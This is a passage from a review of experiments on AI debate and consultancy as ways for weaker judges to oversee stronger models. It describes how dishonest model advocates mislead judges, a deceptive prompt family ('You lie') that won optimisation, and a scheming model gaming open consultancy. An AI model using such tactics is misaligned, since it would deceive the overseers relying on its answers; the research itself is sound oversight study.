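In another run, which used 100 questions, Reedi and colleagues found that instructions based on logic and evidence led for most of the run. In the last two generations, a family of deceptive instructions, whose starting examples included "You lie" and "You invent data", overtook them. The researchers therefore advise against optimising for persuasion alone. They did not test consultancy, so their results do not measure the gap between the two procedures.

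### More rounds helped consultancy

Khan and colleagues also ran debate and consultancy for up to six rounds with GPT-4 Turbo as the advocate. Model judges of the debates were most accurate after one or two rounds. With more rounds, the GPT-4 Turbo judge stayed about as accurate, while the GPT-3.5 Turbo judge became markedly worse.

In consultancy, accuracy rose with the number of rounds. Consultants became less persuasive in later rounds whichever answer they defended, and the drop for dishonest consultants was enough to raise overall accuracy. The researchers suspect that as model judges ask more questions, they become less inclined to agree with a consultant.

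The researchers chose three rounds so that debaters could attack each other's arguments and reply, but this choice was less favourable to consultancy. With more rounds, the headline 22-point gap for GPT-4 Turbo would probably have been smaller.

The reason debate did not improve is less clear. The researchers infer that dishonest debaters become more persuasive to model judges as rounds continue. But when GPT-4 Turbo rated draft arguments, it gave those for the wrong answer lower probabilities in later rounds. The judge may have seen most of the useful evidence by the second round. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used newer models and tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, and likewise found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference.

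### Why human judges made mistakes

People chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Khan and colleagues read all 161 of these sessions and labelled the causes, sometimes giving one session several labels.

In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. If questioning turned up no contrary evidence, the judge couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or there was none. Judges trusted a consultant without plausible evidence in only 14% of these mistakes.

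In 67% of the debates that went wrong, the honest debater chose its quotes poorly. In 26%, it did not respond properly to its opponent, and in 25%, the judge misread the debate or overlooked important evidence. Michael and colleagues found the same two leading causes with human advocates, though at lower rates.

Taking the majority verdict from several GPT-4 Turbo judgments of each transcript raised accuracy by 4 points in debate and lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. Extra votes can correct a careless reading, but they can't recover a passage that the consultant never quoted.

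Combining several people's verdicts improved accuracy in both procedures, raising it from 88% to between 95% and 98% in debate. But each person saw a newly generated transcript, and different consultants might have defended different answers to the same question. The combined consultancy verdicts could therefore draw on evidence for both sides, which an ordinary consultancy does not provide.

People's confidence also helped predict their accuracy in debate. In static debates, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgments, and 94% of those were correct. People tended to be underconfident in debates, while GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident in both debate and consultancy.

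### A small replication

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran the experiment with the researchers' published code. He used GPT-4 Turbo in every role, asked 40 questions and left out best-of-N sampling. The judge was right 40% of the time on its own, 82.5% with debate and 85% with the full story. With a consultant, the judge was right 97.5% of the time when the consultant defended the correct answer and 32.5% when the consultant defended the wrong one.

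Fleming gives the average for consultancy as 57.5%, but his counts of 39 and 13 correct judgments, each out of 40, average 65%. Debate was therefore 17.5 percentage points better than consultancy, and it was 42.5 points better than direct answering. Both differences are in the same direction as in the original results.

The replication, which did not use best-of-N sampling, does not settle whether persuasiveness matters. Consultancy did better than the 54% that Khan and colleagues found with best-of-N, as they would predict. But debate also did better, at 82.5% against their 76%, contrary to their prediction. With only 40 questions, the replication's debate figure has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance could easily explain the difference in debate.

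### The dispute over the abstract

When Khan and colleagues first posted the paper in February 2024, they wrote in the abstract that debate "consistently helps both non-expert models and humans answer questions". The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt liked the paper but called the abstract "somewhat overstated". He wanted it to state that the result came from QuALITY, in a setting where debaters knew more than otherwise similar judges. He also noted that there seemed to be negative results on other tasks. Co-author Dan Valentine replied that the team would add caveats to the abstract. The paper's appendix reports early attempts on tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, where debate mostly failed to help.

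Khan and colleagues' current version, last revised in July 2024, includes both qualifications. The claim now begins "On the QuALITY comprehension task", and the abstract describes the judges as lacking the necessary information but "otherwise as capable". The conference proceedings version still has the original wording, and the paper's title remains unqualified. In his reply, Valentine agreed that questions about a hidden passage are a narrow domain and that debate needed testing in others.

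## Nine tasks with and without a hidden text: the Google DeepMind study

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a much wider range of questions, comparing it with consultancy and direct answering on nine tasks, three with a hidden text and six without. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on both kinds of task, but debate reliably beat direct answering only on the tasks with a hidden text.

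The team had two reasons for testing tasks other than QuALITY. First, Khan and colleagues had found that extra rounds of debate on QuALITY did not help judges, and that model judges did better with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments. Debaters on this task may therefore gain little from pointing out flaws in each other's answers, which is supposed to be debate's main strength. Second, the software that checks quotes may have no equivalent when people supervise far more capable systems.

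Khan and colleagues had tried a few tasks with no hidden text, but Kenton and colleagues point out that the earlier study reported results only for judges that were the same model as the debaters, and so no weaker than them. The new experiments paired one strong advocate with four judges of different ability.

### The nine tasks

| Task | Type | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Extractive | Science-fiction stories |
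| BoolQ | Extractive | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles |
| GPQA-extractive | Extractive | Very hard science questions, with a hidden expert explanation |
| GPQA | Closed | Science questions from the same dataset, with no explanation |
| MMLU | Closed | School and college subjects, including mathematics and the humanities |
| TruthfulQA | Closed | Questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods |
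| GSM8KQA | Closed | School mathematics problems, with short programs as answers |
| PrOntoQA | Closed | Logic exercises, with chains of reasoning as answers |
| MMMU | Images | College-level questions that combine text and pictures |

Each task contributed 128 two-option questions. When a dataset offered more than one wrong answer, the researchers generally picked one at random. A random wrong answer will often be less tempting than the distractors Michael and colleagues selected for their human judges.

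The three hidden texts differ in how much a judge needs them. Nobody can answer a question about an obscure story without seeing some of it, but a language model may be able to answer one about a Wikipedia article without seeing the article. One BoolQ question, which a judge who knows some anatomy could answer without the debaters, asks whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. In a sample debate, both sides relied on the same sentence, according to which the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. One debater argued that this makes the cystic duct part of the common bile duct, and so the same thing. The other argued that two ducts that merge must be separate structures.

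### How the mathematics and logic questions were built

GSM8K is a collection of 8,500 school word problems with numerical answers. One asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes (the answer is five). The judge chooses between two short Python programs rather than two numbers. Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro, an earlier Google model, write 32 programs for each problem, and then ran them. They used a program that produced the known answer as the correct option and one that produced a different number as the wrong option.

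The judge therefore has to work out which of two programs is right by reading them, since it cannot run code. This tests its ability to check a solution more than its ability to solve the problem. The wrong programs contain mistakes that a model made, so they are more realistic than programs with planted errors. The method excludes the easiest and hardest problems for Gemini 1.0 Pro, because there is no pair to offer when all 32 programs are right or all are wrong. Gemini 1.0 Pro was also one of the four judges, so it had to spot the kind of mistake it makes itself.

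A PrOntoQA question lists facts and rules in plain English, such as "Fae is a cat", then asks whether a conclusion is true, for example that Fae is not herbivorous. The dataset supplies a correct chain of reasoning for each question, which the researchers used as the right option. They made the wrong option by negating statements in the chain, changing "is" to "is not" and vice versa.

The judge therefore has everything needed to answer a PrOntoQA question. A patient reader with no special knowledge could check each step against the given facts and find the one that contradicts them. An advocate can still help by pointing to the faulty step, but the judge has to be able to recognise the fault.

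### Advocates, judges and statistics

Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest Google model in the experiment, played every debater and consultant in the main tests. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small model that anyone can download), GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers used no human judges. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so it was the only judge for MMMU.

Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds. The two debaters wrote at the same time, and each chose the most persuasive of four drafts. The judge questioned the consultant between rounds but only read the finished transcript of a debate. As in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, each question had two consultancies, one for each answer.

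Consultants had less space than in earlier experiments, where they could write twice as much per round as a single debater. Kenton and colleagues limited everyone to 150 words per turn, so a judge could read up to 900 words of argument in a debate and 450 in a consultancy. This could favour debate, but it probably did not matter much, since cutting both procedures from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy.

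The researchers used a paired permutation test to decide whether two procedures really differed. They took the judge's results on the same questions under both procedures and randomly swapped or kept each question's two results, repeating this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the difference between procedures was at least as large as the observed one. A small p-value means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

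The researchers ran this test on whole groups of tasks, so the five closed tasks count as one set of 640 questions. They published the accuracies as charts without printed values. The firmest results are therefore the ranking of the procedures and the p-values. The sizes of the gaps in accuracy cannot be compared directly with those Khan and colleagues reported.

### Extractive tasks

On the tasks with a hidden text, the results resembled those of Khan and colleagues, although the models were different and two of the three tasks were new. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro were also more accurate with debate than when answering directly, but Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, was not.

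Every judge, even Gemma 7B, did best when it could read the text. This suggests, as the researchers also conclude, that a weak model uses information better when it reads the source than when advocates select and present it. These results give no reason to replace reading a document with a debate about it if the supervisor can read it.

### Closed tasks

Debate also beat consultancy on the closed tasks. Earlier experiments had shown this advantage only on QuALITY. Debate compared much less favourably with direct answering.

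| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering: extractive tasks | Debate compared with direct answering: closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

As judges, Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best on the closed tasks when they answered directly, without advocates. They did worse with debate and worst with consultancy.

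Kenton and colleagues give more weight to the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, but describe the benefit for these two judges as small or absent. They give less weight to the other two because Gemma 7B may be too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro is no weaker than the advocates. GPT-3.5 is the only judge with a significant gain, and that gain would lose significance after a modest correction for the number of tests. If debate made no difference to any of four judges and the four tests were independent, at least one p-value would still fall below 5% about 19% of the time.

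The researchers acknowledge that debate did not meet their own standard for strong evidence. They still consider it more promising than consultancy, but add that a consultant who is wrong half the time is probably easy to beat.

The researchers report that debate outperformed consultancy "across all tasks", which would include the mathematics and logic tasks, GSM8KQA and PrOntoQA, but they tested these two only as part of the pooled result, not separately. Each has only 128 questions, so for a judge who is right 75% of the time, the margin of error is up to about 7.5 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 points for all five closed tasks together. A small benefit or harm from debate on mathematics could easily go unnoticed.

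### The same science questions with and without an explanation

Differences between the questions weaken the comparison of extractive with closed tasks. A reading question about a space adventure differs from a school mathematics problem in many ways besides the hidden text. GPQA comes closest to removing this weakness, because Kenton and colleagues used it in both forms.

GPQA consists of very difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written so that a web search is little help. In the closed version, the judge and the advocates see only the question and two answers. In the extractive version, the advocates also see an expert's detailed explanation of the correct answer and can quote from it, but the judge sees only what they quote.

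A judge answering alone therefore faces the same task in both versions. If debate adds more in the extractive version, the difference should come from the explanation and how the advocates use it. The same applies to consultancy, so comparing the two versions could in principle show how a hidden text changes what each method adds over a judge alone.

Besides changing the judge's access to information, the explanation makes both advocates more expert than they are in the closed version, because they can read in it which answer is right and why. It also gives the honest debater a ready-made case, while the dishonest debater has to find support in a text written to prove the opposite. Most QuALITY stories are less one-sided, since they were not written to settle the question. A larger benefit from debate on GPQA-extractive could come from any of these changes.

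The researchers included the closed version partly to allow this comparison, but they do not analyse the pair separately in their discussion. They plot accuracy for each version without giving figures, and their significance tests pool GPQA with the other closed tasks and GPQA-extractive with the other two extractive ones. In these grouped results, as expected, debate beats direct answering for most judges when there is a hidden text and rarely when there isn't. The study does not test whether GPQA alone shows the same change, and with 128 questions per version only a large change would be convincing.

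### The image task

On MMMU, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). The paper is inconsistent about how debate compared with consultancy. In the main text, Kenton and colleagues write that consultancy was significantly worse than the other procedures. In an appendix, they write that debate and consultancy differed with a low p-value except on the image task, and note that this group has only one task.

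Both statements appear in the preprint and in the version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. They cannot both be right at the same cut-off, so it is safest to treat debate's advantage over consultancy on images as unconfirmed. Any result on this task would be weak evidence about oversight, because the judge was the same model as the advocates and could see the same pictures.

### Changes that made little difference

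The researchers varied several details to see whether their results depended on them.

Cutting the number of rounds from three to one had no significant effect on debate or consultancy. The debate result agrees with Khan and colleagues' finding on QuALITY. The judge cannot ask questions in a one-round consultancy, so questioning the consultant apparently achieved little on these tasks.

Questioning the consultant could work in individual cases. One TruthfulQA question asked when an artificial intelligence first beat a professional at Go, and a consultant argued for 1996 over 2016. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked for the names of the program and the player. The consultant named a program, Handtalk, but no player, even when asked again. The judge chose 2016, citing the evasive replies. But its first question had already mentioned AlphaGo's famous victory, so it may have been able to answer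 correctly without the exchange.

The result for one-round debates is more surprising. When debaters write at the same time, neither has seen the other's arguments in the first round, so the judge of a one-round debate compares two separate cases without rebuttals. If judges do just as well this way, most of what debate adds on these tasks comes from hearing a case for each answer, and little from the exchange between the debaters. Kenton and colleagues call the result a mildly negative sign, though they suggest models trained to debate might learn to use later rounds better.

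Best-of-4 sampling made no substantial difference to accuracy either, though Kenton and colleagues add in the preprint that it seemed to make debaters more persuasive. Khan and colleagues had found that persuasiveness and accuracy improved together, but they had used more drafts and ranked them by a model's estimated probabilities. The DeepMind team had no access to such probabilities, so they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to choose the best of four drafts. The weaker result may be due more to this selection method than to persuasion itself. It is still discouraging, since best-of-N sampling is meant to stand in for training.

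Other changes affected how the judge worked:

- Showing the judge six worked examples brought no significant improvement. Gemma 7B even stopped giving usable answers to debates on three tasks, probably because the instructions had become too long for it.
- Having the judge write out its reasoning before answering either made no significant difference or lowered accuracy. The researchers suspect that weaker judges then rely on their own reasoning and disregard better reasoning from the advocates.
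- Letting the second debater read the first one's argument before replying made no significant difference, although it gives that debater the last word.
- Judges often favoured whichever answer came first or second, and did so more in debate than in the other procedures. Running each question in both orders left average accuracy about the same, so the researchers recommend simply randomising the order.

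### Stronger debaters and judge accuracy

Kenton and colleagues also repeated the test of whether more persuasive debaters lead judges to the truth. They rated five debaters: the four models that had served as judges, plus Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4 sampling. The debaters wrote only opening arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 512 match-ups spread evenly across the datasets. This is a small sample compared with the tournament run by Khan and colleagues.

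The ratings again used the Elo system, but with 500 instead of 400 in the formula. A 200-point lead therefore predicts a win rate of about 72% rather than the usual 76%, and ratings from the two experiments are not on the same scale.

On extractive tasks, judges were more accurate when debaters had higher ratings, as Khan and colleagues had found. On closed tasks, the five debaters' ratings differed less, and judge accuracy varied less between them. The researchers suggest that judges depend more on what debaters tell them when they cannot get the information elsewhere. Across all tasks, they describe the link between debater strength and accuracy as weaker than in earlier work on QuALITY, and they doubt that the earlier finding extends reliably to other tasks.

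The ratings for correct and wrong answers suggest a reason. All five debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, particularly on closed tasks. But this advantage grew only slightly with a debater's overall strength on extractive tasks, and showed no clear trend on closed ones. If stronger models improve equally at defending correct and wrong answers, using them as debaters won't make judges more accurate.

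In an alternative abstract on the NeurIPS website, Kenton and colleagues write that stronger debaters have a larger advantage when arguing for the correct answer. They don't limit this claim to any type of task, but the published paper supports it only for extractive tasks.

A debater's rating may also depend on how closely its model resembles the judge. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and the researchers speculate that models prefer text written by their own family. Three of the five debaters were built from Gemini models, so such a preference would raise the strongest debaters' ratings for reasons unrelated to the quality of their arguments.

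## Why debate's benefit shrinks when the judge sees everything

When the judge sees everything, debate loses most of its advantage over direct answering. It can still outperform consultancy, as it did on the closed tasks that Kenton and colleagues tested. Both findings make sense if judges trust consultants too readily.

### How one gap can survive without the other

Suppose a judge answers 80% of closed questions correctly without help. In consultancy, the same judge adopts the consultant's answer in 80% of sessions, whether or not it is correct, and relies on its own view in the rest. In 100 sessions with a correct consultant, the judge is right 96 times, in the 80 sessions where it defers and in 16 of the other 20. In 100 sessions with a wrong consultant, it is right only 16 times, because it is wrong whenever it defers. Its accuracy in consultancy is 112 out of 200, or 56%.

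In debate, the judge hears a case for each answer and cannot defer to both advocates. If the two cases are equally persuasive, the judge relies on its own view and scores 80%. That is 24 points higher than in consultancy, even though the judge has learned nothing from the debate.

More generally, let s be the judge's accuracy alone and d the share of sessions in which it defers to the consultant. If the judge defers equally often to correct and wrong consultants, then

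consultancy accuracy = ½ + (1 − d)(s − ½).

If debate only returns the judge to their solo accuracy, s, its lead over consultancy is d(s − ½). For a judge who scores 80% alone, the lead is 0.3d.

| How often the judge defers | Consultancy | Debate | Debate minus consultancy | Debate minus direct answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Half the time | 65% | 80% | 15 points | 0 points |
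| 80% of the time | 56% | 80% | 24 points | 0 points |
| Always | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 0 points |

This lead grows with the judge's accuracy alone, because a more accurate judge loses more by deferring to the consultant. A judge who would otherwise be guessing (s = ½) loses nothing, and the lead disappears. On QuALITY, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 48% alone, debate could therefore only beat consultancy by telling the judge more about the story. On a closed task, debate's whole lead could come from consultants making the judge less accurate.

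Two of the four judges that Kenton and colleagues tested, Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, roughly fit this pattern on closed tasks. But both did worse with debate than they did alone, so the opposing arguments did not simply cancel each other out.

Debate's benefit shrinks partly because the judge has less room to improve. A judge who starts at 80% accuracy can gain at most 20 points, compared with 50 for one who starts at 50%. The advocates' own knowledge also limits the gain. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which played all the advocates in the main experiments, answers 84% of the closed questions correctly when it answers directly. A judge who learned exactly what the advocates believed would also score 84%, so Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge had nothing to gain from learning their beliefs. The weaker judges had more room to improve, but they gained little or nothing.

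### Quotes give the judge new facts

A verified quote from a hidden story gives the judge new and true information, even when the dishonest debater picks a misleading one. On a closed task, debaters can offer only arguments and claims, and the judge has to work out which are sound. If quotes are the reason debate helps so much on extractive tasks, judges should do much worse when the quotes are removed and only slightly worse when the arguments are removed.

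Khan and colleagues tried both changes on QuALITY, with GPT-4 Turbo as advocate and judge. The advocates could only quote the story in one version, only argue in another, and do both in a third. The judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone, in both debate and consultancy. Arguments without quotes make it easier for a dishonest advocate to lie. Adding arguments to quotes lowered accuracy, and the researchers thought this was because free text made dishonest advocates more persuasive. They still used quotes and arguments together in their main experiments because people find that format more natural to read.

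Evidence from people also supports this. In a survey partway through Khan and colleagues' project, 81% of the 16 human judges who responded said they relied mostly on quotes. In 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, it was hard to show with quotes that the correct answer was right. Parrish and colleagues had earlier found that quotes helped people who could skim the story, but that arguments gave no clear further benefit.

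However, debaters who can only quote are still competing. Each side chooses passages that support its answer, so the judge sees evidence that a single advocate might have left out. The test shows that written argument did not help a model judge on these stories. To learn whether the competition itself matters, we would need to compare the debaters' quotes with quotes chosen by a neutral party.

Quotes also explain debate's lead over direct answering better than its lead over consultancy, because a consultant can quote too. In the New York University experiment, human consultants revealed more of the story than human debaters did, but judges were more accurate with debate. The choice of quotes or an opponent's chance to reply must therefore have mattered.

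### Debaters who concede

Before they settled on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debate with nothing hidden from the judge. GPT-4 played both debaters and the judge on ten public benchmarks, including MMLU. Accuracy was lower with debate than when GPT-4 worked alone on every benchmark except TruthfulQA. This was a demanding comparison, because GPT-4 alone used the best of several prompting methods, such as seeing worked examples or being asked to reason step by step. When a weaker model, Claude 2, judged debates between GPT-4 debaters on tasks such as MMLU, it did no better than when it answered directly.

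One problem was that debaters often gave up when assigned a wrong answer. Some conceded outright, and others pointed out subtle errors they had put into their own solutions to reach that answer. Rewriting the instructions did not solve this. Khan and colleagues find this behaviour unsurprising because RLHF encourages honesty. Concessions are rarer on QuALITY, whose long stories usually contain many passages that make the best wrong answer look right. A dishonest debater may have no comparable material for a multiple-choice chemistry question.

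Concessions are a poor explanation for debate's failure to help, though they do make an experiment hard to interpret. A debater who concedes tells the judge which answer it believes, so if debaters always did this, the judge's accuracy would match theirs. Debate with GPT-4 in every role would then do about as well as direct answering, but it did worse. Debate would also clearly help a weaker judge, but Claude 2 gained nothing from it.

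Khan and colleagues warn that concessions inflate accuracy. If the dishonest side concedes every time, the judge is always right, but the procedure is useless for questions whose answers the debaters don't know. Concessions should also narrow debate's lead over consultancy, since a consultant who concedes that the assigned answer is wrong doesn't mislead the judge.

Both research teams want tests with "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions without also training them to be honest. Such models should defend wrong answers more convincingly, which would make the tests more realistic. But debate would not necessarily look better, because the dishonest debater would benefit most.

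### Judges who miss the decisive point

Another possibility is that the debaters argue well but the judge cannot follow them. Kenton and colleagues checked this by reading 24 debates on closed tasks in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, had chosen the wrong answer. Half came from PrOntoQA, the logic exercises, and half from TruthfulQA.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | PrOntoQA | TruthfulQA |
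|---|---|---|
| The judge made a logical error | 11 | 1 |
| The honest debater argued poorly | 1 | 2 |
| The question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater read it in a way that suited its answer | 0 | 6 |
| The judge was inattentive and focused on only part of the question | 0 | 2 |
| The judge needed outside information to decide | 0 | 1 |

In the logic debates, the honest debater often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge still chose the wrong answer. These flaws should have been easy to check, since a PrOntoQA question contains all the facts needed to do so.

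The judge was also the same model as the debaters, so Gemini 1.5 Pro could find a flaw when debating and then overlook it when judging. The debaters wrote out private reasoning before each argument, whereas the judge normally gave only its verdict. But this difference is probably not the main reason the judge overlooked flaws, because judges became no more accurate when the researchers had them reason first.

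When human judges couldn't read the story being debated, their errors most often came from an honest debater overlooking good evidence, both in Khan and colleagues' study and in Michael and colleagues'. A passage that contradicts the dishonest debater may settle the matter once it is quoted, but on a logic exercise the judge still has to work through the objection to see that it is correct.

The 24 transcripts are limited evidence, though, because they come from only two of the five closed tasks and all ended in a wrong verdict. We can't tell from them how often the judge followed a good objection, or whether it would have answered the same questions correctly alone. A judge that ignores the debaters should do about as well as it does alone, so accuracy should fall below that level only if the debate turns some right answers into wrong ones. This could happen, for example, on the ambiguous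 TruthfulQA questions, where a dishonest debater can make an unusual reading of the question seem natural.

More recent work also suggests that the judge affects how much debate helps. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that debate helped in three of five pairings of newer models on code and logic. In the other two, judges often summarised objections without checking them, and the critic was little or no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

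### Judges trained to answer questions

Kenton and colleagues suspect that training puts debate at a disadvantage. Developers choose training methods partly by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks test direct question answering. Users also mostly ask direct questions, so this format may be more common in the training data. Models may therefore have had far more practice answering questions than weighing two opposing cases. If so, training on debates should make them better judges, and the researchers think a limited amount might be enough for debate to beat direct answering.

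Khan and colleagues had already trained a judge in this way, although only for questions about stories hidden from the judge. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo and 569 examples from the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected. When the examples contained only the correct answer, the model became more accurate and matched Claude 2.1, which had not had this training. When they also included the human judges' reasoning, the model became less accurate. The researchers think that copying people's reasoning kept it from learning to weigh arguments efficiently itself.

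Giving the judge two to four worked examples raised accuracy by about 6 points for GPT-4 Turbo but lowered it for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

So at least some models can learn to judge debates better, but this does not show that training would give debate an advantage on closed tasks. A fair test would have to give the judge equal training in direct answering, because a judge trained on hundreds of chemistry debates might improve simply by learning some chemistry.

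Human judges offer another way to test the idea, since they haven't been trained on benchmarks. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts about scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, and hid no text from them. Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model than those in the 2024 experiments, played the advocates. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate (p = 0.028). With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

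Debate can therefore help people even when it has no hidden text to reveal. This fits the idea that models judge badly because of how developers train them, but it fits other explanations just as well. The participants knew little about the topics and started out close to chance, so they had much more room to improve than a model that already scores 80%. Even after the debate, their accuracy was only slightly above chance.

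### Models that were too weak for the test

In his 2024 comments on the paper by Khan and colleagues, Greenblatt suggested that debate without a hidden passage was failing because the models weren't capable enough. Only the strongest models of the time seemed able to judge a debate usefully. GPT-3.5 would be too weak, and GPT-4 or Claude could judge but would be so close to the debaters in ability that any benefit would be hard to measure.

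The results Kenton and colleagues published later that year look much like this. One judge was apparently too weak to benefit, another was as strong as the debaters, and the two in between showed small or uncertain gains.

Khan and colleagues had the same difficulty choosing questions. GPT-4 alone already scored above 70% on every benchmark they had tried, so they turned to GPQA, where it scored below 40% on the original multiple-choice questions. But the debaters seemed to know too little about these questions to argue persuasively. Because GPT-4 played every role, questions that were hard for the judge were just as hard for the debaters. Khan and colleagues recommended retrying weaker judges when more capable debaters became available.

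This explanation can excuse any disappointing result, because there will always be a better model to wait for. Valentine avoided this problem by describing a result that would change his mind. He wanted to see GPT-5 models debate before a GPT-4 judge that could see everything they saw, on tasks where GPT-5 alone does much better than GPT-4. If judging the debate did not make GPT-4 more accurate than answering directly, he would count that as evidence against debate.

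The 2026 experiments come close to this test, with mixed results. Elasky and colleagues saw debate help in their three most capable pairings of models, but they mainly compared it with an advocate defending its own answer, not with direct answering. Carro and colleagues compared each judge with its own earlier answers. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (p = 0.068). Both results are close to the usual cut-off for significance, and in most of their tests with model judges, the researchers found no gain comparable to that of human judges.

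Newer models have therefore made debate useful in some cases where nothing is hidden from the judge, which partly supports Greenblatt's view. But a judge that scores 85% alone is hardly too weak to understand the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 did not benefit. For debate to help, the debaters need to know something the judge doesn't, and the judge needs to recognise it when they point it out. A more capable judge is better at recognising a good point but has less to learn from the debaters.

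### What a hidden text stands in for

Researchers disagree about how well experiments with a hidden text represent the supervision of more capable systems. Michael and colleagues defend the design by pointing out that a language model draws on far more information than any one person has. Neither the evidence behind a difficult scientific question nor a whole short story would fit into a debate, so the judge has to rely on what the debaters select. Judges in the human debates saw only a small part of the story, which Michael and colleagues consider promising for questions that involve far more material than a judge could study.

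Khan and colleagues also give practical reasons for hiding the text from the judge. A judge that can see the text can ignore the transcript and work out the answer itself, so hiding the text forces it to use the debate. Hiding the text also creates the gap between judge and debaters, so the judge can be the most capable model available. In their experience, weaker judges were easily misled by trivial features of an argument, which made the results confusing.

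Kenton and colleagues, however, describe the judge in these experiments as "artificially" limited. It could answer most of the questions if it had the story, and every quote gives it another piece. Enough rounds of quoting would remove this information gap completely, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge, but would not remove a gap in reasoning ability.

Greenblatt made the related objection that hiding a passage from an otherwise similar judge assumes that future AI systems will know more than their supervisors without being smarter. He thought this possible but far from certain. He suggested physics questions as a more natural test, with a clearly weaker model as the judge and that model's own attempt at each problem as the baseline. Carro and colleagues likewise chose advocates that outperform their judges on general benchmarks, so that the gap between them would not depend on a single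 advantage such as access to a text.

The hidden-text test is fairer for some jobs than for others. Someone who has to check an AI system's summary of 10,000 documents is in much the same position as the judge of a QuALITY debate. They could understand any page but don't have time to read them all, and software can confirm that a quote is genuine. By contrast, someone checking a new mathematical proof may have every page and still need help with the reasoning.

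Khan and colleagues accept that their results apply only where debaters can offer verified evidence. They suggest that debates in other fields could use different tools, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. But they also note that a model may know things from its training that it cannot easily cite and that no particular tool can easily verify. Neither kind of experiment closely matches this case, because the judge lacks a fact, as on QuALITY, but has no verified quote to settle the matter.

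## Letting the advocate choose its answer

In the experiments described so far, the researchers told each advocate which answer to defend. An AI system in ordinary use would usually defend an answer it had picked itself, and it would often be right. Roger therefore thinks that a consultant assigned a random answer is too easy to beat. Kenton and colleagues, who used such consultants themselves, agree that this is probably a weak baseline. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues interpret debate's win over such a consultant as meaning that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

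### Accuracy when the advocate is usually right

The accuracy formula for consultancy gives equal weight to correct and wrong consultants. If the advocate picks the correct answer with probability c, the formula becomes

judge accuracy = c·a + (1 − c)(1 − b),

where a and b are still the rates at which the judge accepts correct and wrong answers. Setting c to ½ gives the original formula. A judge who always accepts the advocate's answer (a = b = 1) now scores c, not 50%.

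In the New York University experiment, human judges accepted about 88% of correct answers from consultants and 40% of wrong ones. If those rates held however often consultants were right, judge accuracy would be 0.60 + 0.28c, where c is the share of consultants' answers that are correct. With c at 50%, accuracy would be 74%, ten points below the 84% that judges scored in debate. With c at 86%, consultancy would match debate, but a judge who accepted every answer would do slightly better than either. The rates would probably change, though, because judges who knew that consultants were usually right would trust them more.

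### Roger's proposal

In *Open consultancy*, Roger describes consultancy as a way of training a model. In the ordinary version, the model earns a reward equal to the probability the judge gives its assigned side. In open consultancy, the model picks the side itself. After training, the developer takes whatever side the model picks as the answer, without asking the judge.

Roger wants the method to work even for a scheming model, meaning one that is secretly trying to subvert its developers. If the best case for the correct answer convinces the judge more than the best case for the wrong one, a model trained to be as convincing as possible gets more reward by defending the truth, even if it would prefer to mislead. If the two cases are equally convincing, a scheming model can pick the wrong answer every time without losing reward, whereas assigning answers at random would leave the judge right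 half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew the two cases were equally convincing for a question should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

He also argues that open consultancy can beat debate. In one of his examples, true answers are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reactions are very noisy. The noise decides most debates, so the judge is right only about half the time. A model choosing its own side cannot predict the noise, so it always does best to choose the true answer, and it is right every time.

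The model may also benefit from thinking before it chooses. If a question depends on a long calculation, a debater with an assigned answer risks producing a result that helps its opponent. A model free to choose its answer can do the calculation first and then defend the result. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy, with a model trained by reinforcement learning, would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY. For GPQA, where he assumed the model would reason before choosing, he gave 50%.

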